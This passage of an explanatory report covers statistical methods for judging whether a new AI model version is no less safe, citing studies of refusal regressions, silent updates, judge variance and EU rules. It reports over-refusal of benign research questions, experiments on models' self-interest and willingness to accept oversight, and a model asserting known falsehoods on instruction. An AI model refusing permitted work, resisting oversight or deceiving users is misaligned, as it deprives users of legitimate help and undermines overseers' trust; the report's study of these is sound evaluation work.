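When only a few cases have changed, the evaluator can avoid the normal approximation with a sign-flip test. If the update had no effect, each dᵢ would be as likely to be positive as negative. The software gives each dᵢ a random sign, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. In the example with 50 cases, this also gives p = 0.63.

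The evaluator can use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the average change. The software draws N cases at random from the suite, allowing repeats and keeping each case's answers together, then recalculates the average change. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the suite has clusters, the software should draw whole clusters. Drawing individual answers from the pooled set would repeat the mistake of treating answers to the same case as independent.

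### Errors that more cases do not reduce

Even a correctly calculated standard error can be too small if it accounts only for variation in the cases and the model's sampling. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, reports that ordinary standard errors were 40% to 60% smaller than ones that also accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of prompts.

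The ordinary formula divides the variance between cases by N, so the standard error approaches zero as the suite grows. But if one judge with one set of instructions labels every answer, that judge's strictness shifts the whole result, however many cases there are. The confidence interval narrows without accounting for how the result would differ under another judge.

In a safety example, Messing had three judge models label 141 answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge used five versions of its instructions at three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination, for 50,760 labels in total. The choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety rate, and disagreement between judges over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeats of the same request accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three sets of instructions instead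 of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

Messing also used 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers to simulate the effect of adding data. With one judge and one set of instructions, the nominal 95% interval was about right for 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 it contained the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time.

Some published intervals leave out even the variation between cases. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 89-task test of AI agents, the leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Intervals based on reruns are suitable for a claim about those 89 tasks, but people usually read a leaderboard as a ranking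 of general ability.

The 40% to 60% figure doesn't apply directly to a comparison of two versions. Most of a fixed judge's effect cancels in the difference, unless its error rates differ between the versions. Messing's model doesn't include such differences, so the standard error of a difference could be too small by more or less than that figure. Relabeling both versions' answers with a second and third judge would show whether b − c stays roughly the same.

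### When the test settings decide which model looks safer

A paired test compares two versions under one set of settings, and different settings can reverse the result. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral 0.3 and Yi 1.5). It varied the prompt template, the decoding method (greedy or one of two temperatures), the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring rule. One rule read the label from the model's written answer, while the other compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed list of options.

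For each pair of models, they counted how many combinations of settings favoured each model. For the least stable pair on each benchmark, the table gives the share of combinations that contradicted the more common verdict. A share of 50% would be an even split.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Combinations | Share contradicting the usual verdict | Rankings seen, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
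| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognizing hate speech | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing suitable settings. Only one of the six required a temperature of 0.7.

Some of this instability comes from the scoring rules, which measure different things. When Li and colleagues used only the probability-based rule, the ranking on TruthfulQA never changed. Under the same rule, the verdict for at least one pair still reversed on the other four benchmarks when only the template and the number of examples varied, though on BBQ this happened in just one of the 12 combinations.

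These shares overstate how often settings would overturn a well-supported verdict. Li and colleagues counted any difference in score as a verdict, even a single item out of about 295, and on ToxiGen the three models' average scores were within about five points of each other. Such near-ties can reverse by chance. But the settings often changed scores by much more than these gaps. Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across settings. Some low scores came from answers that the software could not parse, but all six rankings on XSTest still occurred when the researchers dropped the settings where this happened often.

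The study compared models from different developers, and none of its benchmarks tested jailbreaks. Two versions of one model might respond more similarly to a change of settings than those models did, or the new version might need a different prompt from the old one to do well. Evaluators can check by repeating the comparison with a second template, and should give most weight to the settings that users will get.

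Developers should also run both versions through the same testing software. Li and colleagues tested one Qwen model with three widely used packages, using the same nominal settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages drew their own samples of questions and scored the answers differently. A developer who compared an old score from one package with a new score from another could see a gap that large even if the model hadn't changed.

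## What have comparisons of real model releases found?

Most comparisons of real releases report only average rates, but *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) followed individual prompts across Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and found a clear regression towards over-refusal. In May 2026, the researchers asked each version the same 141 questions about protein research, five times per question, using the same short system prompt throughout.

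The questions come in 47 sets of three. The questions in each set involve the same kind of task, but the target is benign in one (an ordinary human protein), borderline in another (from a dangerous pathogen) and dual-use in the third (from a tightly regulated organism or a toxin). A panel of three judge models labelled the answers.

| Refusal rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
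| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

From Opus 4.5 to 4.6, no prompt's majority label changed. From 4.6 to 4.7, 23 prompts went from usually answered to usually refused, and none went the other way. Twenty-one of these were benign and two were borderline, although the paper's discussion describes all 23 as benign. Opus 4.7 therefore usually refused about two-thirds of the benign prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered.

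Weidener and colleagues call this a calibration regression because the new version refused more legitimate research requests without refusing a larger share of dangerous ones. But the older versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not have shown an improvement on those prompts. It also included no jailbreaks, which Opus 4.7 might have handled better or worse than the older versions.

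### Counting prompts instead of answers

The paper's main test, McNemar's, compares pairs of single answers, one from each version. In 112 pairs, Opus 4.7 refused and Opus 4.6 did not, and in one pair the reverse happened. Pooling repeated answers this way overstates the evidence. The pairing is also arbitrary, since the first answer from one version has no special connection to the first answer from the other.

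Counting each prompt once gives 23 changes toward refusal and none away from it, with an exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)²³, or about 0.0000002. This p-value may be too small, because similar prompts could have changed for the same reason. The prompts cover eight kinds of task, and seven of these had at least one new refusal. Counting each kind of task once gives seven changes toward refusal and none away from it, with a p-value of 0.016, so the new version almost certainly refused more often.

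It is slightly less certain which prompts changed. Even a complete switch, from zero refusals in five answers to five in five, gives p = 0.008 in Fisher's test. The Bonferroni threshold for 141 prompts is 0.00035, so no single prompt's change could be statistically significant after correction.

The comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 provides a rough noise floor. Only 6 of 703 pairs of answers differed, three in each direction, so chance is unlikely to explain more than a few of the 23 changes. Nearly all the answers to those 23 prompts also seem to have changed, since five answers per prompt allow at most 115 discordant pairs and the test found 113 in total.

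Weidener and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 for every model, but Opus 4.7 accepts only the default temperature, so it may have run at a different setting from its predecessors. Such a difference could hardly explain why so many near-certain answers became near-certain refusals.

### The same model name, weeks apart

A model can also change without a new version number. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology questions written by experts. For an ordinary user, models should refuse to answer 398 of the questions, which could help someone cause serious harm, and should answer the other 144. The researchers asked each model every question ten times. On 2 July 2026, they repeated the test on four models, using the same model names, questions and grading.

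| Model | First run | Dangerous questions refused, first run | Refused on 2 July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |

Sampling randomness can't explain the three large changes. Each run produced 3,980 answers to the dangerous questions, so if nothing had changed, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of at most 1.1 points. The smallest of the three changes is more than ten times that.

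The standard error does not account for a change in the testing procedure, such as an update to one of the three models that graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.8, tested the same way as the other models, scored almost the same both times, and all four models' results on the harmless questions moved by no more than about two points. These steady results are some evidence against such a change.

Neither check is perfect, because Opus 4.8 refused nearly all the dangerous questions and most models answered nearly all the harmless ones, which left less room for these results to change. Opus 4.8's runs were also five weeks apart, compared with seven for the other models. But if the grader had become stricter or more lenient, refusals should have shifted in the same direction for all the models, and Gemini's rose while GPT-5.5's and Grok's fell.

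The averages also imply a minimum number of questions that got worse. GPT-5.5's average fell by 14.9 points across 398 questions, the same drop as if about 59 questions had gone from always refused to never refused. No question can fall by more than 100 points, so at least about 59 must have got worse. For Grok 4.20, the minimum is about 49. The true numbers could be much higher if many questions got only slightly worse or if improvements on some questions offset losses on others.

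Marshall and colleagues report the net number of questions that changed status within each theme. Gains and losses can cancel out, so Gemini may now answer some questions that it used to refuse, despite its large improvement.

Their results for successive Claude releases show how a total can hide such changes. For each version, they list by theme the dangerous questions that it refused at most six times in ten. The lists contain 24 questions for Opus 4.6, 20 for Opus 4.7 and 22 for Opus 4.8. From 4.6 to 4.7, the total fell by four but the count in one theme rose from one to two, so Opus 4.7 must have refused at least one question less often than 4.6 did, and at least five more often. From 4.7 to 4.8, the counts rose by one in two themes, so Opus 4.8 must have refused at least two questions less often than 4.7 did.

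Those three changes could easily be chance, because a question near the cutoff can cross it without any real change in the model. If a model refuses a question 65% of the time, two runs of ten answers will put the question on different sides of the cutoff about half the time. The researchers have ten answers per question from each run, enough to test for large changes on individual questions. They could publish the counts without revealing the questions. Weidener and colleagues similarly released identifiers and each model's results for 15 especially dangerous prompts, but not the text.

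Comparisons between versions can also mislead when a model's behavior changes but its name doesn't. GPT-5.4 refused 73.3% of the dangerous questions in April. GPT-5.5's refusal rate was 6 points lower than that when first tested in May, and 21 points lower in July. Without a second run of GPT-5.4, an evaluator can't tell whether the older version had changed too.

The same problem appeared a year earlier with the original GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and pushback in long conversations. It compared tests run through the programming interface in early October with results that the SpiralBench test's creators collected in mid-August, soon after GPT-5's launch. The paper describes a "complete reversal of behavior" in GPT-5, while GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates. As with Opus 4.8, GPT-4o's steady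 results make a general change in the test a less likely explanation. But the comparison uses average scores, so it doesn't show which conversations changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) detects such changes with a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same distribution. In a simple version, an evaluator collects answers to the same prompts on two dates and measures how much they differ. The evaluator then shuffles the answers between the collections many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The researchers checked candidate tests on a million answers from five models, including compressed copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern marking text as machine-written).

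A test like this can show that a service has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. If a model starts to begin refusals with "I can't help with that" instead of "I'm sorry", the test may detect a change even though every answer is still a refusal. It could also miss a rise from 0% to 5% in the unsafe rate of a few prompts, because nearly all the text would look the same. The test is therefore best used to decide when to repeat the full safety suite. An evaluator can run it often because it needs no safety labels.

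### A changed model or a changed filter

A refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter, a separate system that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Knowing which one caused a refusal helps explain a change and predict whether it will last, because a company can alter a filter at any time without retraining the model.

The evidence of a changed filter is clearest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a service blocks a request, it can return a special code instead of a written refusal. Marshall and colleagues found that the share of Gemini's refusals returned as such codes rose from 0% in May to almost 100% in July. They attribute Gemini's improvement to safeguards that changed after the model's release. Their results don't establish what caused the declines for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20.

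The evidence for Claude is less direct. Of the 2,223 refusals Weidener and colleagues recorded from four Claude models, 99.8% had the same reason code, "safety policy". They suggest that a filter with a few standard refusals produced this pattern, since a model reasoning about each request would probably give more varied explanations. But the figure partly reflects their coding rule, which automatically gave that code to any answer a service had blocked.

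Other results in the paper support the filter explanation better. In a follow-up test, the service itself blocked the vast majority of the requests that Claude models refused. Changing the system prompt also made little difference to Opus 4.7. Its overall refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100% across four alternative system prompts, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranged from 0% to 87%. Opus 4.7's rate had little room to rise, but it didn't fall much either, even when the system prompt described the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work. On the benign prompts, that description raised the rate from 92% to 100%.

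The similarity between the older Claude models also hints at a shared filter. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.9%, 33.3% and 32.3% of benign requests, and the two Opus versions agreed on almost every answer. Separately trained models would probably differ more if the refusals came from the models themselves. The researchers tested all the versions in the same month, so the results describe how the older ones behaved as Anthropic served them in May 2026, which may differ from how they behaved at release.

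If a shared filter explains the agreement, Opus 4.7 may have had a stricter filter. The 23 new refusals would still be real changes for users, but they would be weak evidence of how the model itself had changed. The filter would also mostly explain the low noise between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a model's own refusals might be less consistent.

*BioTIER* supports the finding that Opus 4.7 refused too much. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the harmless questions, while most of the other strongly safeguarded Claude models answered 86% to 89%. But the two benchmarks gave different results for Sonnet 4.6. In *RefusalBench* it refused benign prompts about as often as Opus 4.6, but in *BioTIER* it answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, the lowest share of any model. The questions, settings and test dates all differed, so the cause of this discrepancy is unclear.

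A filter can also hide a regression in the model. Suppose the old version gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests in some category and has no filter. The new version would give unsafe answers to 30%, but its filter blocks 95% of those. Users then get unsafe answers to only 1.5% of requests, so the update looks like an improvement. If the company later loosens the filter, or offers the model through another service without it, the regression will reappear.

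An evaluator should store the service's stop code with every answer to tell blocked requests from written refusals, and should report the two separately. The code doesn't show how the model would have answered without the filter. A developer can find out by running both versions with the filter off, and can then test the complete service. An outside evaluator can sometimes reach the same model through a second provider, although that provider may have its own filters.

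### When averages are all there is

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* compared older and newer models from four developers on 726 prompts designed to get harmful answers. Half combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. Each model answered every prompt once, and people rated how harmful the answers were. The table gives the share of prompts that got a harmful answer.

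| Old model to new model | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and match the changes it reports, but its main text gives different rates for the older models.

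GPT's overall rise of 8 points combines a large deterioration on prompts with images and a small improvement on text prompts. At least 65 of the 363 prompts with images must have gone from a safe answer to a harmful one, and at least about 15 text prompts must have gone from harmful to safe. Pixtral improved on average, but anywhere from zero to more than 270 of its answers could be newly harmful.

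Because the study collected only one answer per prompt, it also can't separate regressions from sampling randomness in individual cases. Different groups rated the two generations, 17 people for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, so a change in standards may have shifted the results. That alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because stricter raters should have made all four newer models look worse, and two looked better.

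*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, which covers 21 open models, is more reassuring. It reports that refusal and harmful compliance vary less within a model family than between families, even across several generations. The over-refusal rates below are for two of those families, and they support this finding much better for Qwen than for Llama.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
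|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.6% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OR-Bench | 10.4% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| XSTest | 9.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| BOLD | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The paper's discussion of Llama on ToxiGen mentions the rise from 6.6% to 8.6% but omits the 17.1% in between. From Llama 2 to 3.1, over-refusal rose on ToxiGen and fell on the other three tests, so the direction of the change depends on the test. The difference between the two families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), but with only three generations per family, the test had little power.

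A stable refusal rate does not show that the model's response to each prompt was stable. Qwen 1.5 refused 3.24% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts and Qwen 2.5 refused 3.32%. They may have refused nearly the same prompts, or two sets with no overlap, in which case 6.6% of the prompts changed label. On knowledge questions, Cacioli found many large shifts in a Llama comparison even though the average barely changed.

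To find out which happened with refusals, researchers would need to match the labels prompt by prompt and compare the flips with those between repeated runs of the same version. The repeated runs are needed even with greedy decoding, which the 21-model study used. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found that only 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical in a repeat run, and the few percent of verdicts that flipped nearly cancelled out in the averages. The Llama and Qwen weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can still run both comparisons.

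## When can an evaluator say that a new version is no less safe?

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not show that the new one is just as safe. In the earlier suite of 1,000 cases, a typical single run showed no significant difference (p = 0.36) after an update that completely reversed five of them. That result is also compatible with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the average unsafe rate.

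### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin, which is the largest rise in the unsafe rate that would still be acceptable. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least that much, and the evaluator can claim otherwise only if the results make the assumption implausible. The calculation is

upper bound = measured rise + 1.645 × standard error,

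and the new version passes if the upper bound is below the margin. A version that is worse by the full margin then passes only about 5% of the time.

The table applies a one-point margin to four results. The last row covers the update that reversed five cases and uses ten answers per case from each version.

| Test | Measured rise | Upper bound | Significant rise? | Rise below one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
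| 100 cases, 2 flips each way | 0 | 3.3 points | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 cases, 17 flips to unsafe and 12 to safe | 0.5 points | 1.4 points | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 cases, 12 flips each way | 0 | 0.8 points | No | Yes |
| 1,000 cases, ten answers each | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | Yes | Yes |

The first three tests found no significant rise, but only the third supports a claim of non-inferiority. In the fourth, the new version is significantly worse on these 1,000 cases but still passes, because the rise is smaller than the margin. For a claim about similar cases in general, the upper bound would be 0.95 points, which also passes.

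The evaluator should choose the number of cases based on the margin. With this mix of cases, an update that changed nothing would pass about 65% of the time on a suite of 1,000 cases with one answer each. It would need about 1,500 cases to pass 80% of the time, or about 6,000 if the margin were half a point.

The margin should depend on how much extra harm is acceptable, not on what the test can detect. A margin of one percentage point allows the average unsafe rate in this suite to rise by more than half, from 1.8% to 2.8%. Over a million similar requests, that increase would mean 10,000 more unsafe answers.

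The evaluator also has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. Someone who had already seen an upper bound of 1.4 points could choose a margin of 1.5 and report success.

Small rises can also add up over successive updates. If ten updates each raise the unsafe rate by half a percentage point, each could pass when compared with its predecessor, but the total rise would be five points. An evaluator can detect this by also comparing every new version with one fixed older version.

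An equivalence test checks for change in both directions. The evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the change, and the versions count as equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. For unsafe answers, a non-inferiority test is usually enough, because a decrease isn't a problem. But over-refusal needs its own non-inferiority test, because a version could pass the test for unsafe answers by refusing more requests of all kinds.

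### A rule for single cases

The update in the last row of the table passes even though five cases went from always safe to always unsafe. With a precise enough test, an update could pass with nine such reversals in a suite of this size. It could pass with many more if improvements in other cases offset them, however narrow the margin. A claim that a new version is no less safe therefore needs a rule for single cases as well as a limit on the average.

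For ordinary cases, an evaluator can say that a new version is no less safe if a search of the whole suite, with fresh answers for every flagged case, confirms no regressions. The evaluator should also report the search's chance of finding regressions of various sizes, since a weak search will usually confirm none even when some exist.

For severe cases, the evaluator can choose a list in advance and set a limit, such as 5%, on each case's unsafe rate. A case's rate can't have risen by more than its current value, so this also limits the rise, and the evaluator only needs to sample the new version. If none of 60 answers to a case are unsafe, the upper bound on its rate is just under 5%. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of cases, because every case has to pass, and a list with even one case at 5% or above would pass less than 5% of the time.

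This rule is very strict. Suppose the list has 18 cases, each with a true unsafe rate of 0.1%, far below the limit. The list would still fail about two times in three, because at least one of the 1,080 answers would be unsafe. If the evaluator instead takes 93 answers per case and allows one of them to be unsafe, the limit is still 5%, but the same list passes 93% of the time. People should read any unsafe answer that the rule allows, since a single one may be serious enough to stop a release.

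### How small a change can a test detect?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan, describes how to measure a test's precision before relying on it. Kaplan compared versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

The test had three sets of questions. Thirty questions tested for self-interest, for example by checking whether the model would decline access or resources its task didn't require. Another 30 tested whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Kaplan worded each of these 60 questions in six ways. The third set contained 35 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled the answers.

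Kaplan began with same-version tests on 40 set-ups, each a combination of model, training and settings. On self-interest, two runs of the same set-up typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 set-ups, the number expected by chance. There was one such error on the oversight questions and none on the harmful requests.

Kaplan scored the same answers twice and found that the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons on self-interest, so most of the noise came from the models. More questions would therefore have improved precision much more than a better judge. The judge's share was largest where the model's answers varied least, as expected from the earlier calculation of judge errors. Scoring answers twice reveals only random errors, so these percentages exclude any consistent bias.

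The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, it is 2.8 times the standard error. The table gives the minimum detectable change in percentage points for three of Kaplan's comparisons.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
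| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test was most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because the model gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, which left little room for variation. In the representative comparisons Kaplan reports, the minimum detectable change on harmful requests ranged from 11 to 23 points.

An imprecise test can miss a serious regression. When Kaplan trained Qwen on medical questions with correct answers, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87% to 79% with reasoning on. With 35 requests, Kaplan could not distinguish this drop from chance. With reasoning off, the same training lowered the refusal rate by 31 percentage points.

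Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the minimum detectable change requires four times as many questions. Reducing it from 14.7 points to 1 point would require about 7,600 harmful requests instead of 35.

### Passing in one setting and failing in another

A test that finds no change is reassuring only if it would have detected a harmful change. To check this, Kaplan made the models worse by known amounts. Kaplan trained each version on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a different share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones, and compared it with a version trained only on correct answers.

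These are the results for Qwen. The self-interest columns give the percentage-point change in the share of desired answers, and the medical columns give the share of harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
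| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged. The 90% interval for its change was within 2.9 points of zero, so it passed an equivalence test with a margin of five points. With reasoning off, it had moved 30 points. Measurements of its internal activity also showed that training had changed it substantially.

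The harmful requests followed the same pattern. A second judge rated the answers from 1 to 7, and the average rating didn't change with reasoning on but fell by 1.4 points with reasoning off.

Even brief reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the 75% version's self-interest score was 21 points lower with no reasoning but only 5 points lower after 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan suggests that the training may have mostly affected direct answers because its examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning may restore the effects of the model's original safety training.

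An evaluator who tests a model only with reasoning on therefore can't claim it is no less safe with reasoning off. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. Default settings can also differ between versions, as they do for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the evaluator should compare both versions in every setting users can choose.

The result for the 25% version with reasoning off was inconclusive. Its self-interest score fell by 4.7 points, with a 90% interval from −9.2 to +0.3. The fall was not statistically significant, but the interval extended beyond the five-point margin. The model had clearly changed, since it gave harmful answers to 8% of the medical questions.

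The equivalence result for the 75% version is also weaker than it looks. Kaplan treated five points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but did not fix it as a formal margin before measuring. The versions with reasoning on also ran on different servers, and the unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Adding 3 points to the bound of 2.9 would raise it to about 5.9, outside the five-point margin. Some of the difference between servers may come from scoring, because one gap of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan set aside answers that took no clear position.

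Discarding unfinished answers may also have hidden some of the harmful change, since a later experiment suggested that the longest reasoning showed more of it. When Qwen used up its token limit while still reasoning, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. Even the version trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions.

Both models are small, with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Kaplan changed them deliberately and trained most versions only once. The gap between reasoning on and off could be much smaller in a large commercial model after an ordinary update. An evaluator can measure the gap in a given model only by testing both settings.

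### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check a safety claim only if they know which version the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored the public documentation of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 questions. These are the results most relevant to comparing versions:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
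| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| New safety evaluations after major updates | 6 |
| Release notes that flag safety-related changes | 2 |
| The exact version that it evaluated | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match the model they use to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these developers compare the safety of their versions, but outsiders can't confirm that the results apply to the model they are using. For instance, the GPT-5 system card (OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks) gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Outside developers can choose a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not identify which dated version OpenAI tested.

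Only Anthropic named the exact version, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as partly meeting the standard. Anthropic ran the Claude Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each one with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the model hasn't changed. Six of the nine developers also have legal terms that prohibit outside benchmarking or could discourage it.

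One person assigned the scores, although a co-author later checked the evidence for them. The scores measure what developers disclose, so a low score doesn't show that a developer tests poorly.

Abraham and Bucknall propose running a full new evaluation when refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change by a large enough amount, but they don't specify that amount. The threshold would have to be larger than the tests' minimum detectable change, or sampling randomness could trigger evaluations of unchanged models.

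A high score for comparing versions is also little evidence of good statistics. None of the 29 questions covers the number of answers per case, confidence intervals or results for individual cases, so a developer could get full credit by reporting just two averages. Most of the comparisons that Abraham and Bucknall describe are of this kind. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives the change in refusal rates and safety scores from Gemini 3 Pro.

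Developers also make general statements about how versions compare. *Claude Fable 5*, a 2026 system card from Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 generally "perform similarly to our previous models" on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. This is an equivalence claim, so readers need a margin to know how large a difference it allows. A general statement also isn't enough because performance can be stable overall while getting worse on one of the most sensitive subjects, as it did here with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

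Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. Other companies that build on the model write their own system prompts, so that change would not protect their users. A claim that the regression is fixed therefore has to specify which system prompt it applies to.

Anthropic reports a regression in honesty for a later model, Mythos 5.1, which complied more often than recent Claude models with instructions in system prompts to assert claims it knew to be false. This disclosure is useful, but users with a particular application would also need to know which prompts caused the problem and how often.

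### "Similarly safe" under the EU code

In the European Union, a developer can avoid some requirements by showing that a new model is no less safe than an earlier one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. For each risk, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

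- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

The code gives no number for the margin of error or for the "sufficiently wide safety margin" it also requires to allow for uncertainty.

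The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" could mean only that the difference is not statistically significant, in which case a small benchmark makes it easier to pass. Suppose the old model completes 3 of 100 dangerous tasks and the new one completes 6. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 6 percentage points, so the new model would pass despite completing twice as many. The phrase could instead mean that the margin of error itself must be negligible. The developer would then need a test large enough to rule out a meaningful rise, as in a non-inferiority test. This second reading fits the code better, since the European Commission lists large samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

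The benchmark condition seems to be mainly about dangerous capabilities, where a lower score is safer. A model that was no more capable but refused less often could still meet it. The developer would then have to consider the drop in refusals under the third condition, which covers tendencies and safeguards, but only differences the developer knows about. A developer that never looked for regressions in individual cases wouldn't know of any, although the required safety margin should allow for some of this uncertainty.

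A model that qualifies for every identified risk needs no independent outside evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to send the regulator, the EU's AI Office, an updated report every six months. The code's full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, still requires the developer to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, explain how scores compare across versions, and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If five cases in 1,000 had reversed, five random examples would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

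The code seems to prevent small increases in risk from adding up over a chain of updates. A reference model must either predate the code or have completed the full risk assessment, and a model that used the exemption has skipped part of that assessment. The remaining weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the process, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

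The exemption also applies to models released together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time and demonstrates the safety of Opus. A smaller model is likely to have weaker dangerous capabilities, but it may refuse less reliably, so the developer should test its refusals separately.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. Such requests could eventually clarify how large a margin the Office will accept.

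### What a claim should report

For readers to judge a claim that a new version is no less safe, the evaluator should report at least the following:

- the exact identifiers of both versions, the test dates, and all the settings, including temperature, reasoning, system prompt and any filters
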